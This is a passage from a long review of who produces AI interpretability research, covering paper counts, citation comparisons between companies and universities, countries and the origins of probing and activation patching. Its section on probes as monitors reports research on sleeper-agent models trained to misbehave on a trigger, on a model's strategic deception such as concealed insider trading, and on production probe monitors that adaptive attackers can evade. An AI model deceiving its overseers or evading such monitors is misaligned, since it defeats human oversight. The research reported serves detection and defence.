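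### Leading a paper and appearing on one

The team searched the first pages and acknowledgements of the safety papers for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model checked each match and chose the organisation that had presumably led the work. By this count, the training programme MATS came first with 48 papers, followed by Mila, an academic AI institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. Companies rank very differently against other organisations when papers are counted by any affiliation, with Google DeepMind on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

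These organisation figures cover all safety papers, including those on red-teaming and alignment training, so they are not a ranking of interpretability groups. OpenAI's 74 papers, for example, could be mostly about training methods, and MATS could easily rank higher or lower in interpretability than in safety as a whole. The post does not break the figures down for interpretability alone, but the project's data and code are public, so someone could attempt it.

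Google DeepMind researchers appear on about 65 safety papers that another organisation led. OpenAI led at most 42 of its 74, because leading more would have put it in the top three. The post attributes the gap between the two counts to company researchers co-authoring and mentoring outside projects. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found a similar pattern in AI research generally. When papers at two top conferences had both company and university authors, the first author usually came from a university. A first author normally does most of the work in this field, so an any-affiliation count probably overstates how much of the research companies carry out, though it may be a fair measure of how many projects they influence.

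The lead-organisation count is biased in the other direction. A company gets credit for leading a paper only if its own staff led it, whereas a fellowship programme such as MATS counts as the host even if it appears only in the acknowledgements. The team also admits that it was lenient with non-corporate organisations. It credited Mila with some papers that Mila members only co-authored or mentored, but did not do the same for Google DeepMind or Anthropic. It also estimates that it missed around 10% of affiliations. Only six papers separate first place from third, so the order of the top three means very little.

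### Growth outside the safety organisations

The team could retrieve the full text of roughly 2,300 safety papers, and about 600 of those had a confirmed link to an organisation or funder on its list. The share with such a link fell from 5 of 9 papers in 2019 to 150 of 954, or 16%, in 2026.

Nine papers are too few for a reliable starting point, but the decline does not depend on them. Subtracting the 2026 figures from the totals leaves about 450 linked papers out of some 1,330 in the previous seven years, or about a third. So the specialist organisations were publishing more than ever while their share roughly halved. Missed affiliations could explain only a little of the decline. If the team overlooked one link in ten, the true share for 2026 would be about 17%. A hand-compiled list may also leave out newer organisations, which would affect the most recent years more.

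A paper can count as linked to a safety organisation that only funded it, so a university group's paper would count if the group had a grant from Open Philanthropy. The acknowledgements of 120 papers credit this grant-maker. The share of papers that safety organisations wrote themselves must therefore be even lower than the linked share.

The team concludes that most of the growth comes from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations. Presumably many of them work in ordinary university departments, and some at companies not on the list. The count does not separate the two groups, so it doesn't show whether universities or companies produce more. It does make it hard to argue that a few famous laboratories and nonprofits account for most published safety research.

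Like any count of conference papers, this one leaves out informally published work, which the team says makes up a large part of safety research. The team recommends reading the results as a history of how safety entered mainstream machine learning, and the omission matters little for that purpose.

### Interpretability at the language conferences

The tracker leaves out ACL and EMNLP, the two main conferences on natural language processing, where much of the academic work on language models appears. In *From Insights to Actions* (2024), Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues counted the papers in these conferences' interpretability and analysis track. The number grew 78%, from 90 in 2020, the track's first year, to 160 in 2023. That was the fastest growth of any track that had existed since 2020.

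These papers are a broader group than the tracker's 657. Mosbach and colleagues include any work whose main aim is a deeper understanding of how language systems behave or function, so a study of where a model fails can qualify even if it doesn't examine the model's activations. Even so, 160 papers in a single year is well above the 101 safety papers of every kind that the tracker found at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2023. A count limited to safety papers from the general machine-learning conferences that year would have left out most of this academic work.

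Mosbach and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether anyone used interpretability research, since critics had complained that it rarely helps people build better models. They started with all ACL and EMNLP papers from 2018 to 2023 and added every paper that cited them or that they cited, producing a network of 185,384 papers. They compared tracks using the citation success index, which is the chance that a randomly chosen paper from one group has more citations than a randomly chosen paper from another group published in the same year. A score of 50% means neither group has an advantage.

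The index is useful because a few famous papers can distort an average. Suppose three interpretability papers have 2, 10 and 30 citations, and three translation papers have 1, 5 and 100. The translation papers have the higher average, 35 against 14, but only because one of them has 100 citations. There are nine ways to pair a paper from each group, and the interpretability paper has more citations in five of them, so its index is 56%. In 2023, interpretability papers had a modest advantage over machine translation papers, with a 57.1% chance of having more citations. Only the tracks on ethics and on large language models did better against interpretability that year than machine translation did.

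Most citations to interpretability papers came from other subjects, though this was also true of other tracks. This result relies on a program that predicted the subject of papers outside the original set. Mosbach and colleagues tested how well it recognised interpretability papers, and it was right 78% of the time on one test set and 88% on another. They also measured how often a paper lies on the shortest chain of citations between two other papers, a sign that it connects different areas. By this measure, interpretability was the second most central track, after large language models.

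A 2024 survey covered 138 researchers and practitioners, 61% of whom did not do interpretability research themselves. Of the 138, 133 considered the research important. Among those outside the field, 60% said it had given them research ideas. Most respondents thought progress in language processing would have been slower without it, but not impossible. They rated it least important for engineering large language models, and 31% said it was not important there at all.

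The survey is probably biased in the field's favor, because Mosbach and colleagues advertised it partly through their own networks. But respondents who worked on interpretability, or who read a lot of it, thought it had contributed less to progress than other respondents did. They may have had a more accurate view. Or, as Mosbach and colleagues suggest, they may have been judging the average paper, while outsiders had read only the best ones. In a reading of several hundred papers, many new methods drew heavily on interpretability findings, but the most influential papers from other areas tended to cite such findings without depending on them.

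This evidence shows that a mainly academic literature was growing quickly and that other researchers were using it, but it doesn't show which institutions produced the papers.

### Later figures from the same venues

The track's growth after 2023 is harder to follow. The programme chairs of ACL's *The 63rd Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2025) report 8,360 submissions and 1,699 main conference papers. The chairs of ACL's *The 2025 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing* (2025) report 8,174 and 1,811. Neither group gives a number for interpretability, but the Annual Meeting's chairs chose "Interpretability and model analysis" as one of five panel themes, which at least suggests that the subject remained prominent.

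The 2025 edition of BlackboxNLP, the specialist workshop, received 99 submissions and accepted 28 full papers and 26 extended abstracts. If the track stayed anywhere near its 2023 size, the main conferences were by then accepting far more interpretability work than the workshop.

### Why the totals disagree

Published totals for interpretability research range from about two dozen papers to about 13,000. Much of the difference disappears when the totals cover the same years and subject.

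Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, analysed 80,814 papers from ACL, the computer-vision conference CVPR and the tracker's three conferences, using a program that picked key phrases from titles and authors' keywords. They found "mechanistic interpretability" at three of the five conferences, in 13 papers in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's 23 items for the same term were from 2024. Their count is close to the 27 conference papers from that year, but this is probably a coincidence, since they searched a general academic database. Most of the apparent gap between 23 and 100 is a single year of growth.

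The number of papers carrying this label almost quadrupled from 2024 to 2025, while the total number of papers at the conferences rose by 38%. Some of the increase may come from academics adopting the term for work they would once have called "analysis" or "probing". Khanbayov and Kurban think the topic could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027, but their method has a mixed record. When they applied it to data up to 2022, it flagged 71 topics as likely to grow rapidly, and only 19 of them had tripled by 2025. It also missed "interpretability", which more than quadrupled, because the term was too old to count as new.

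The tracker's list of papers is almost the same as Khanbayov and Kurban's where the two overlap. For ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2025, the tracker has 12,249 papers and they have 12,391, a difference of about 1%. Missing papers therefore don't explain why the tracker has 657 interpretability papers while they count 140 on mechanistic interpretability for 2023 to 2025. The tracker covers more years and a wider subject. It also uses a model to classify papers from their abstracts, which can identify a study of induction heads as interpretability even if the phrase isn't in the title or keywords.

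Searches for fixed phrases can miss a large share of the relevant papers. For *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, Jacovi (2023) first searched for papers containing at least two terms from a list that included "saliency" and "feature importance". Of 100 papers sampled from the results, 99 were about XAI, but the search found only 3,101 papers. Jacovi then added papers from other researchers' lists and followed citations to and from the papers already found, which brought the total to 5,199. The first search had missed about 40% of these, and Jacovi expects that many less-cited papers are still missing.

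A looser search counts too many papers. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) describes a search for NLP interpretability that returned 14,676 papers. A language model removed the irrelevant ones, leaving 2,009, or about one in seven. In a hand check of 100 papers, 96% of those the model had kept were relevant.

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the highest total, about 13,000 studies on "AI mechanisms", not limited to one year or a few conferences. The studies form a database that supplies ideas to an AI system that proposes and runs its own interpretability experiments. Including papers on neighbouring subjects does little harm for this purpose and may even help, so the figure is best read as a generous estimate of the literature that an interpretability researcher might find useful.

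| Source | What was counted | Years | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kowalska and Kwaśnicka | "Mechanistic interpretability" in Web of Science | 2024 | 23 |
| Khanbayov and Kurban | The same phrase as a topic at five conferences | 2025 | 100 |
| Mosbach and colleagues | Interpretability and analysis track at ACL and EMNLP | 2023 | 160 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Safety-related interpretability at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 2019–2026 | 657 |
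| *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* | NLP interpretability, after filtering | 2015–2024 | 2,009 |
| Jacovi | XAI in all fields | To 2022 | 5,199 |
| Wang and colleagues | Studies of "AI mechanisms" | To 2026 | About 13,000 |

The two smallest totals in the table are the most misleading about who produces the research, because searching for the phrase favours the community that uses it. Counting papers from a fixed list of conferences, with a person or a program reading each abstract, is a better method.

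### Which countries the papers come from

Most evidence about countries comes from studies of explainable AI (XAI). Shrinivasa, Swamy and colleagues (2026), in *A Bibliometric Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, analysed 1,521 documents from the open database OpenAlex. The United States had authors on 373 of them, the United Kingdom on 167, Germany on 151, India on 148 and China on 137. The figures for the top twenty countries add up to 1,735, more than the number of documents, so papers with authors in several countries were counted once for each country. International teams wrote almost half of the American papers and two-thirds of the British ones.

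XAI also looks largely academic in the same data. No company that builds frontier models is among the 20 organisations with the most citations. The only company on the list appears to be the research arm of the Spanish telecoms firm Telefónica, which is there because of a single paper. The University of Washington, where researchers developed LIME and SHAP, comes first. It has 19 documents, as do the University of Pisa, the Technical University of Berlin and a Fraunhofer institute in Germany.

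Europe looks much stronger as a bloc than as separate countries. The seven EU members in the top twenty have a combined 463 documents, more than the American total, although this counts a paper twice if two of them share it. Toner and Acharya (2022), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found something similar in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*. They used a map that groups papers by who cites whom, and identified two groups mainly about interpretability, with 3,521 and 1,483 papers. The United States led, and the European Union was a close second. Toner and Acharya suggest that the EU's 2016 data protection law may have encouraged this work by raising the prospect of a legal right to an explanation of automated decisions.

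China was well behind in both interpretability groups, even though its output on robustness had grown rapidly. But Toner and Acharya left out a group of papers on language models because it mixed interpretability with other topics. Some of those papers studied how the models represent language, so the result is weak evidence about Chinese work on NLP interpretability. It also describes the field before 2022.

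Later estimates of China's position differ. China ranks fifth in Shrinivasa and colleagues' data, with 9% of documents. They also report on a larger study, in which Celepkolu and colleagues (2025) covered 13,961 Web of Science records and identified the United States and China as the dominant contributors. The larger study is probably the better guide to volume. The smaller sample includes only publications in English, and its documents average 123 citations each, which is very high, so it probably favours older and better-known papers.

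*Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), covers AI safety research as a whole from 2018 to 2023. Of the articles it counts, 30% had authors from American organisations, 18% from European ones and 12% from Chinese ones. Among the most-cited tenth of articles, China's share was 18%, about the same as Europe's. Tsinghua University ranked fifth among all organisations, and the other nine in the top ten were American, led by Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. ETO defines safety very broadly, counting about 45,000 articles, and omits those published only in Chinese, so these percentages could be quite wrong for interpretability.

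National totals also don't show who employs the researchers. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* found that most of the institutions active in joint company and university papers were in China. The two most productive companies there were Alibaba and Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American firm. A paper from Microsoft's laboratory with Tsinghua co-authors would count towards China by location and towards an American company by ownership.

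None of these studies gives China's share of mechanistic interpretability research. Chinese universities do work on it. For example, *Mechanist*'s first author and both corresponding authors are at Zhejiang University. To estimate the share, somebody would have to record the authors' countries for a set of papers like the tracker's 657.

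## What the AI companies publish and how often it is cited

Conference counts leave out much of Anthropic's interpretability research, and some of its competitors', because the companies publish it only on the web. Two groups of researchers have therefore also searched company websites. Their counts suggest that Anthropic published most of the mechanistic interpretability papers from three leading AI companies between 2022 and mid-2024, and that company papers on generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) are cited far more than university papers. The evidence that companies lead interpretability as a whole is much weaker.

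### Eighty safety papers from three companies

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) wrote *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* to help funders avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway. They collected papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, dated January 2022 to July 2024, on how to develop AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. They checked the three companies' websites by hand and searched the preprint server arXiv for papers with safety-related words in the title. A paper qualified if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author listed the company as an affiliation. This comes close to counting papers by lead organisation, so a university-led paper with one Anthropic co-author would usually not qualify.

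They found 80 papers and assigned each to the category that fitted best. Mechanistic interpretability was the second-largest category, with 19 papers, or 24%. The largest, with 31, was research on improving human feedback, which includes training models on people's preferences. Robustness had 10 and safety evaluations 9, and no other category had more than 3. For comparison, the interpretability track at ACL and EMNLP had 160 papers in 2023 alone, though it covers a broader subject.

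Delaney and colleagues credit Anthropic with 12 of 17 interpretability papers, but their total is 19. The 17 is probably left over from their first version, which missed some relevant papers because of an error in the code that searched arXiv. They published a corrected version on 25 September 2024 but seem to have overlooked this sentence. If the correction only added papers, Anthropic had between 12 and 14 of the 19, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI shared the other five to seven.

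Anthropic's lead is probably real, but the search method exaggerated it. The search missed at least three Google DeepMind papers from the period, two of them on improving sparse autoencoders, because their titles lacked the search terms and the company's website did not link to them. It included Anthropic's "Circuits Updates", collections of short research notes, because Anthropic's website listed them as papers, but excluded comparable progress reports that Google DeepMind's team posted on the Alignment Forum. Adding just the three missing papers would give the other two companies eight to ten papers between them, still fewer than Anthropic.

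For the months before DeepMind and Google Brain merged in April 2023, the count covers only DeepMind. It therefore omits Google Brain's interpretability papers from 2022, although Google had been the most active company in the field's early years.

The boundary of the interpretability category matters less. Delaney and colleagues have a separate category for "honest AI", which covers methods for getting models to report what they believe. Some of these methods read or change a model's activations, so they would count as "mechanistic" in the broad technical sense. But the category has three papers, so moving all of them would raise the interpretability total only to 22.

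A company might fund interpretability research to help it recruit. Delaney and colleagues doubt that many customers notice the research, but think it impresses the technical staff companies want to hire. The research might also help a company build better models, since it is hard to improve a system that nobody understands. Regulation could either encourage or discourage this research. If governments require explanations of automated decisions, a company that understands its models will have an advantage, but a company might also worry that progress in interpretability would prompt governments to introduce such rules.

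They also suggest that the interest may reflect Anthropic's own values and history. This fits the record well, because Olah and other members of the Circuits team had brought the work with them from OpenAI. General commercial incentives would apply to all three companies, so they do not explain why one of them published about two-thirds of the papers.

### Five companies and six universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares five companies with six American universities, a comparison Delaney and colleagues did not make. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, collected from the open database OpenAlex and the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. Papers from OpenAlex had to have a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer" in the title or abstract. The table gives the study's fractional counts,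 with citations divided in the same way as papers, and ranks each group by citations per paper.

| Institution | Citations per paper | Papers | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 278 | 64 | 17,709 |
| Meta | 196 | 64 | 12,584 |
| Anthropic | 131 | 62 | 8,127 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 72 | 969 | 69,453 |
| Microsoft | 32 | 369 | 11,973 |
| **All five companies** | **78** | **1,527** | **119,845** |
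| University of Washington | 30 | 433 | 13,010 |
| Stanford | 24 | 828 | 19,701 |
| UC Berkeley | 23 | 421 | 9,705 |
| MIT | 20 | 607 | 12,276 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 19 | 878 | 17,030 |
| New York University | 17 | 411 | 7,136 |
| **All six universities** | **22** | **3,578** | **78,858** |

The universities published more than twice as many papers as the companies, but the companies received about 50% more citations. Google published 63% of the company papers and received 58% of the company citations. The other four companies together received about 50,400 citations, well below the universities' total.

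These figures cover all generative AI research, including papers that introduced popular models and training methods. People often cite such papers because they used the model, so the totals are a poor guide to interpretability. Strauss and colleagues identified 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability with a keyword search and then had a language model check the results. By fractional count, the universities had 438 of these and the companies 255. That is about one in eight university papers and one in six company papers.

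Google published more safety papers than any of the six universities, but the other companies did not stand out by number of papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had far more citations for their safety research than any of the universities. Strauss and colleagues attribute this to the companies' work on alignment and model testing. They treat interpretability as a separate category and do not name it as a source of the companies' advantage. A company could rank high for safety citations because of one famous paper on training methods, even if it had published nothing on interpretability.

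Their categories also make it hard to isolate interpretability. "Interpretability and transparency" included any method for explaining a model's behaviour, so it was broader than Delaney and colleagues' category. But each paper could have only one label, and the alignment category explicitly included deception by models, so a paper that used activations to detect deception could reasonably have been labelled as alignment instead.

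### Missing papers and missing institutions

OpenAlex contained no Anthropic papers, so Strauss and colleagues were right to add papers from the company's website. They did the same for OpenAI, partly by reusing Delaney and colleagues' data. But they also counted research blog posts from these two companies, and they did not search the websites of Meta or university groups in the same way. Their count could therefore include a short post from Anthropic but would omit a similar one from a Stanford group.

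OpenAI's total of 17,709 citations omits about 13,000 citations to "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (Ouyang et al., 2022). The dataset included only an early version of the paper, which had no citations. Counting the published version would raise OpenAI's total to about 30,700. The published version had more citations than all of MIT's papers in the table combined.

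One paper can affect the average so much that the average is a poor guide to how often an ordinary paper is cited. The citation success index that Mosbach and colleagues used avoids this problem, but nobody seems to have applied it to company and university papers on interpretability.

The choice of universities is a bigger problem for studying interpretability. The six are all American, and they do not include Northeastern, Harvard, Tel Aviv University or the Technion, whose researchers produced some of the best-known work on the internals of language models. The study also leaves out nonprofits such as Redwood Research and EleutherAI. Adding more universities would raise the academic total, whereas the five companies already include most of the leading Western developers. The study compares only eleven prominent institutions, so the balance between all universities and all companies could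 be very different.

Strauss and colleagues were surprised by how few papers the companies and universities wrote together. This seems to conflict with the conference tracker, which lists Google DeepMind researchers on many safety papers led by other institutions. Part of the explanation may be that many of the companies' partners are outside the six universities. Strauss and colleagues also assigned each author to a single institution, so someone with posts at both MIT and Anthropic would count for only one.

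In 2026 Strauss and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in *IEEE Access*. It uses the same sample, so it covers nothing after March 2025.

### Why company papers attract more citations

The citation advantage is older than the current generation of AI companies. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, examined 10,772 papers from three leading conferences between 2015 and 2019. In every year, papers whose authors were all at companies had a higher median number of citations than papers whose authors were all at universities. Because these are medians, a few famous papers cannot explain the difference.

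Companies differ widely in how often their papers are cited. Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023), in *The Elephant in the Room*, studied 78,187 papers on natural language processing. They divided each institution's median citations by the age of its papers, to avoid favouring older work. On this measure, Meta had 8.0 citations a year and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had 4.5. Stanford had 3.2, ahead of Microsoft (2.8) and IBM (1.6). Abdalla and colleagues suggest that companies have more one-off successes and that university research is more consistent. Meta's papers, for example, had an average of about 114 citations but a median of 20.

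The study also found that the share of language research papers with at least one author from a large technology company rose from 5% in 2017 to 14% in 2022. At EMNLP, it reached about a quarter. These figures exclude OpenAI because the study covered only the 100 largest publicly traded technology companies.

Some company research, such as Anthropic's work on induction heads, clearly deserves its citations. But citation counts also depend on factors other than quality, so they don't by themselves show that company research is better. Three of these factors probably matter a lot here.

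Hiring may explain some of the companies' higher citation average, because, as Hagendorff and Meding point out, companies recruit academics who are already successful. If a researcher's papers were often cited at a university and still are after a move to Google, the company's average rises even though its research environment may have added nothing. The conference studies did not follow the same people before and after they changed jobs, which would have been a good test, so they cannot separate the effect of working at a company from the effect of whom companies hire.

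The effect of fame on citations is harder to measure. Many people read what OpenAI or Anthropic publishes because they use its products, and a widely seen paper will probably collect more citations than an equally good one from an obscure group. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* offers some indirect evidence. It summarises earlier research by Michael Färber and Lazaros Tampakis, who found that AI papers with company authors received more citations and more attention online than purely academic ones. It also describes a program trained to tell joint company and university papers from papers without company authors, using only their abstracts. The program was right just 61% of the time on a balanced sample, where guessing would be right about half the time. The two kinds of paper therefore seem to cover fairly similar subjects, so subject matter alone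 probably does not explain the difference in citations. They could still differ in quality, which an abstract may not reveal.

Strauss and colleagues also tried to account for subject, using a statistical model that adjusted only for whether a paper was about safety and, if so, for its category. In this model, a company paper had up to about a 9% chance of ranking among the most-cited 1% of papers, compared with at most 1 or 2% for a university paper. The model did not adjust for the paper's age, the number of authors or their earlier success, all of which affect citations.

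The third advantage is early access to strong models, which matters particularly for interpretability. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to find features in a version of Claude, including ones related to deception, bias and unsafe code. Turning some of these features up or down changed the model's behaviour. Delaney and colleagues chose this paper to illustrate how interpretability might reduce risks, though they note that Templeton's team claimed only that the approach could plausibly be useful. Outsiders could try the method on open-weight models but could not examine Claude's internals, so anyone who wanted to mention what researchers had found in a large commercial model had to cite Anthropic.

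The citations are deserved, because the experiment was difficult and informative, but they also partly reflect who had access to the model. If Anthropic had given a university group the same access, that group might have published something similar and received the credit.

Citations are an even worse guide to who had an idea first. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that their figures do not measure originality, and that universities often establish the concepts that companies later refine. If academics were right that newcomers to interpretability ignored earlier language research, citation counts understate the academic contribution because the newcomers did not cite that work.

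Citations still show that company papers influence what other researchers read and discuss, but not that the companies did most of the work or the best work.

### Are companies publishing less?

Paper counts become less informative if companies stop publishing. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that the number of generative AI papers fell between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep drop at Google DeepMind. They cite an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that DeepMind had slowed its research releases to protect its competitive position. They also think the drop reflects DeepMind's change from a laboratory devoted to research to one also responsible for Google's Gemini models.

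The size of the decline is doubtful, though. The same data show drops at Carnegie Mellon, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington, even though these universities had no comparable commercial reason to stop publishing and leading conferences were accepting more papers every year. The database may have been slow to add recent papers, or authors may have changed the words they used in titles and abstracts. Google DeepMind's drop was larger than the others, so a change in policy could explain part of it, but probably not all.

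*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 OpenAI posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025 and 233 Google DeepMind papers from 2023 to 2025. A language model classified each one as safety research or not, based on its title. The share of safety research fell at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind.

Anthropic's apparent decline is weak evidence that it was doing or publishing less safety research. The count omitted its alignment blog, where it publishes many safety results. Its main blog may also have carried more posts about products such as Claude Code, which would lower the share of safety posts even if their number stayed the same. Google DeepMind's share has a different problem, because the company publishes a lot of research on science and other subjects unrelated to language models. The count has no category for interpretability.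 The conference tracker has more recent data, up to 2026, but its company totals also cover safety as a whole.

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, the author mentions knowing safety researchers at Google DeepMind who seem to find it harder than researchers elsewhere to get resources or permission to publish. This account is second-hand and gives no examples, but it suggests that the limits affect safety research as well as work on making models more capable.

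The reported restrictions may have affected interpretability less than other research. Delaney and colleagues considered it relatively unproblematic to publish, unlike some research on defending models against attacks, which could help attackers. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described its disappointing results and change of direction in detail in December 2025, several months after the restrictions. OpenAI published its work on sparse circuits in late 2025, and Anthropic has since described its team's new priorities. All three companies were evidently still willing to publish some interpretability research, although these examples don't show how much they held back.

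Delaney and colleagues expect interpretability to help companies build more useful models, but they say elsewhere that companies may withhold safety research when it would help competitors. If both are true, companies are least likely to publish the most commercially valuable interpretability results.

The recent turn towards applied work could add to the pressure not to publish. A paper on how a company uses activations to catch its newest model misbehaving might show an attacker what to avoid, which is less of a risk with a paper on how a small model recognises repeated text. Applied work of this kind therefore has more in common with the robustness research that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep private.

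## Where three widely used methods came from

Paper and citation counts are a poor guide to who invented a method, because the paper that introduces an idea counts as much toward the total as the hundredth paper that applies it. Probing, activation patching and sparse autoencoders are used by many interpretability teams and have histories long enough to trace. In each case, researchers, mostly academics, published the basic idea before the leading AI companies took it up. Companies later did much of the work of scaling probing and sparse autoencoders. The paper that people associate with a method was often not the first to present it.

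### Probing

To test whether a language model keeps track of verb tense, for example, a researcher runs it on thousands of sentences, records the activations at one layer, and labels each sentence "past" or "present". Without changing the language model, the researcher then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from the activations, and tests it on new sentences. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results, and compares the total with a threshold.

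Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces probing to two papers at the same conference in September 2015. In *What's in an Embedding?*, Köhn (2015), at the University of Hamburg, trained linear classifiers on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language systems use to represent words. In seven languages, the classifiers identified part of speech well, and tense, number, gender and case fairly well. In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), at Stuttgart and Trento, looked for facts about the things that words refer to, such as countries. Both studies used embeddings that give a word the same numbers in every sentence, so neither yet examined the inside of a network as it processed text.

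In 2016, Xing Shi, Inkit Padhi and Kevin Knight at the University of Southern California probed the internal states of a translation system for grammar. That August, Adi, Kermany and colleagues tested whether the vector for a whole sentence preserved its length, its words and their order (*Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, 2016). The team came from Bar-Ilan University, IBM's laboratory in Haifa and MIT, so probing involved industry as well as universities from early on.

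One of their results shows why probes need careful interpretation. A classifier given a plain average of a sentence's word embeddings picked the right length band 45 to 65% of the time, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common band. Nobody had designed the average to store length. But positive and negative numbers tend to cancel out when many vectors are averaged, so longer sentences produce averages closer to zero, which the classifier could use.

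Alain and Bengio, at Mila in Montreal, came to linear probing from image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), they called their classifiers "probes" and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In the image model ResNet-50, a probe on the input misclassified 99% of test images, and the error fell almost steadily with depth to 31% near the output.

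Researchers differ on who should get credit for probing. Google DeepMind researchers in 2026 credited linear probes to Alain and Bengio. Belinkov puts the 2015 word-embedding papers first and treats the image work as a parallel proposal. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues credited Shi's and Adi's teams in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (2018). They were mostly at Facebook AI Research, and they turned probing into a standard set of ten tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences, and released them publicly. One of them, Marco Baroni, had co-written the 2015 paper from Trento, so Facebook's contribution came partly from an academic who already knew the method.

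### The control-task criticism

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, so "dog" might always be category 17. A probe could predict these labels only by memorising which label went with each word.

A small neural network probe identified parts of speech with 97.3% accuracy, but it also scored 92.8% on the random labels. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and only 71.2% on the random one. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It was 4.5 points for the small network and 26 for the linear probe, so the linear probe's success is better evidence about the model.

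Tiago Pimentel and colleagues objected to the design of this test in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). A control task is unlike real language because it always gives a word the same label, while a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. They also argued for using the most powerful probe available, since it gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. According to Belinkov, later work found that their alternative measure and selectivity lead to almost the same conclusions.

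Experiments also supported the other objection to probing, that a model may not use what a probe finds. Abhilasha Ravichander, Belinkov and Eduard Hovy trained models on data in which a property never varied, so it was useless for the task. Probes could sometimes recover the property anyway.

### Probes as monitors

Company teams took up probes to catch dangerous requests, a use that this objection affects much less. The probe has to give a reliable warning, whether or not the model itself relies on the information the probe detects. Probes also take little extra compute, because the model has already computed the activations while answering.

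In April 2024 Anthropic used probes on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave when given a trigger. Anthropic built the probes from the models' activations on simple contrasting prompts, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered with yes and with no. The probes worked well across several models and triggers, but Anthropic left open whether they would detect deception that researchers had not trained into a model. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tested linear probes on more realistic deception by the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B, including concealed insider trading. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, they reported that the probes scored a deceptive response higher than an honest one 96% to 99.9% of the time.

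Anthropic and Google DeepMind both published production-scale systems in January 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that used a linear probe to screen every exchange with Claude and sent only suspicious ones to a second stage that needed more compute. The system used about a fortieth as much compute as a version that checked every exchange with a separate language model. On real traffic it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with the 0.38% Anthropic had reported for its previous generation.

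In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, where a harmful passage may be a small part of the text. New designs that respond to the most suspicious part helped. The team also combined probes with a language model, which it consulted only about uncertain cases, fewer than 10% of the total. This combination missed fewer attacks than the language model alone. Google has since put such probes into public versions of Gemini, although the team found that they did little to stop attackers who adapt to them. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly review of papers, described the two companies' designs as strikingly similar and independently developed.

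By November 2026 a smaller company, Reflection AI, was also using the method. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe training a probe there on over a million labelled pieces of conversation. The probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text, when both were set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. The comparison may favour the probe, since its training data and the test data were labelled by the same process. Alfano and colleagues still see poor accuracy, difficulty locating the harmful passage, and the computation needed to score every token as obstacles to wide adoption.

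The Reflection AI probe has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running summary of the conversation. Hewitt and Liang would have had reason to distrust such a probe as evidence of what a model knows, because the probe may do much of the computation itself. That doesn't matter for a monitor, as long as the probe keeps working on new data.

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests more directly what a model uses, by copying activations from one run into another. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". If copying one component's activation from the first run into the second moves the answer towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark, and the model uses that information.

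The researcher measures a component's effect by how far patching it moves the model's output. Suppose the model's score for "Paris" is 4 points higher than for "Rome" on the first prompt and 4 points lower on the second. If patching one component makes the two scores equal, it has closed half of the 8-point gap. The researcher repeats this for other components and positions in the text to map where the information travels.

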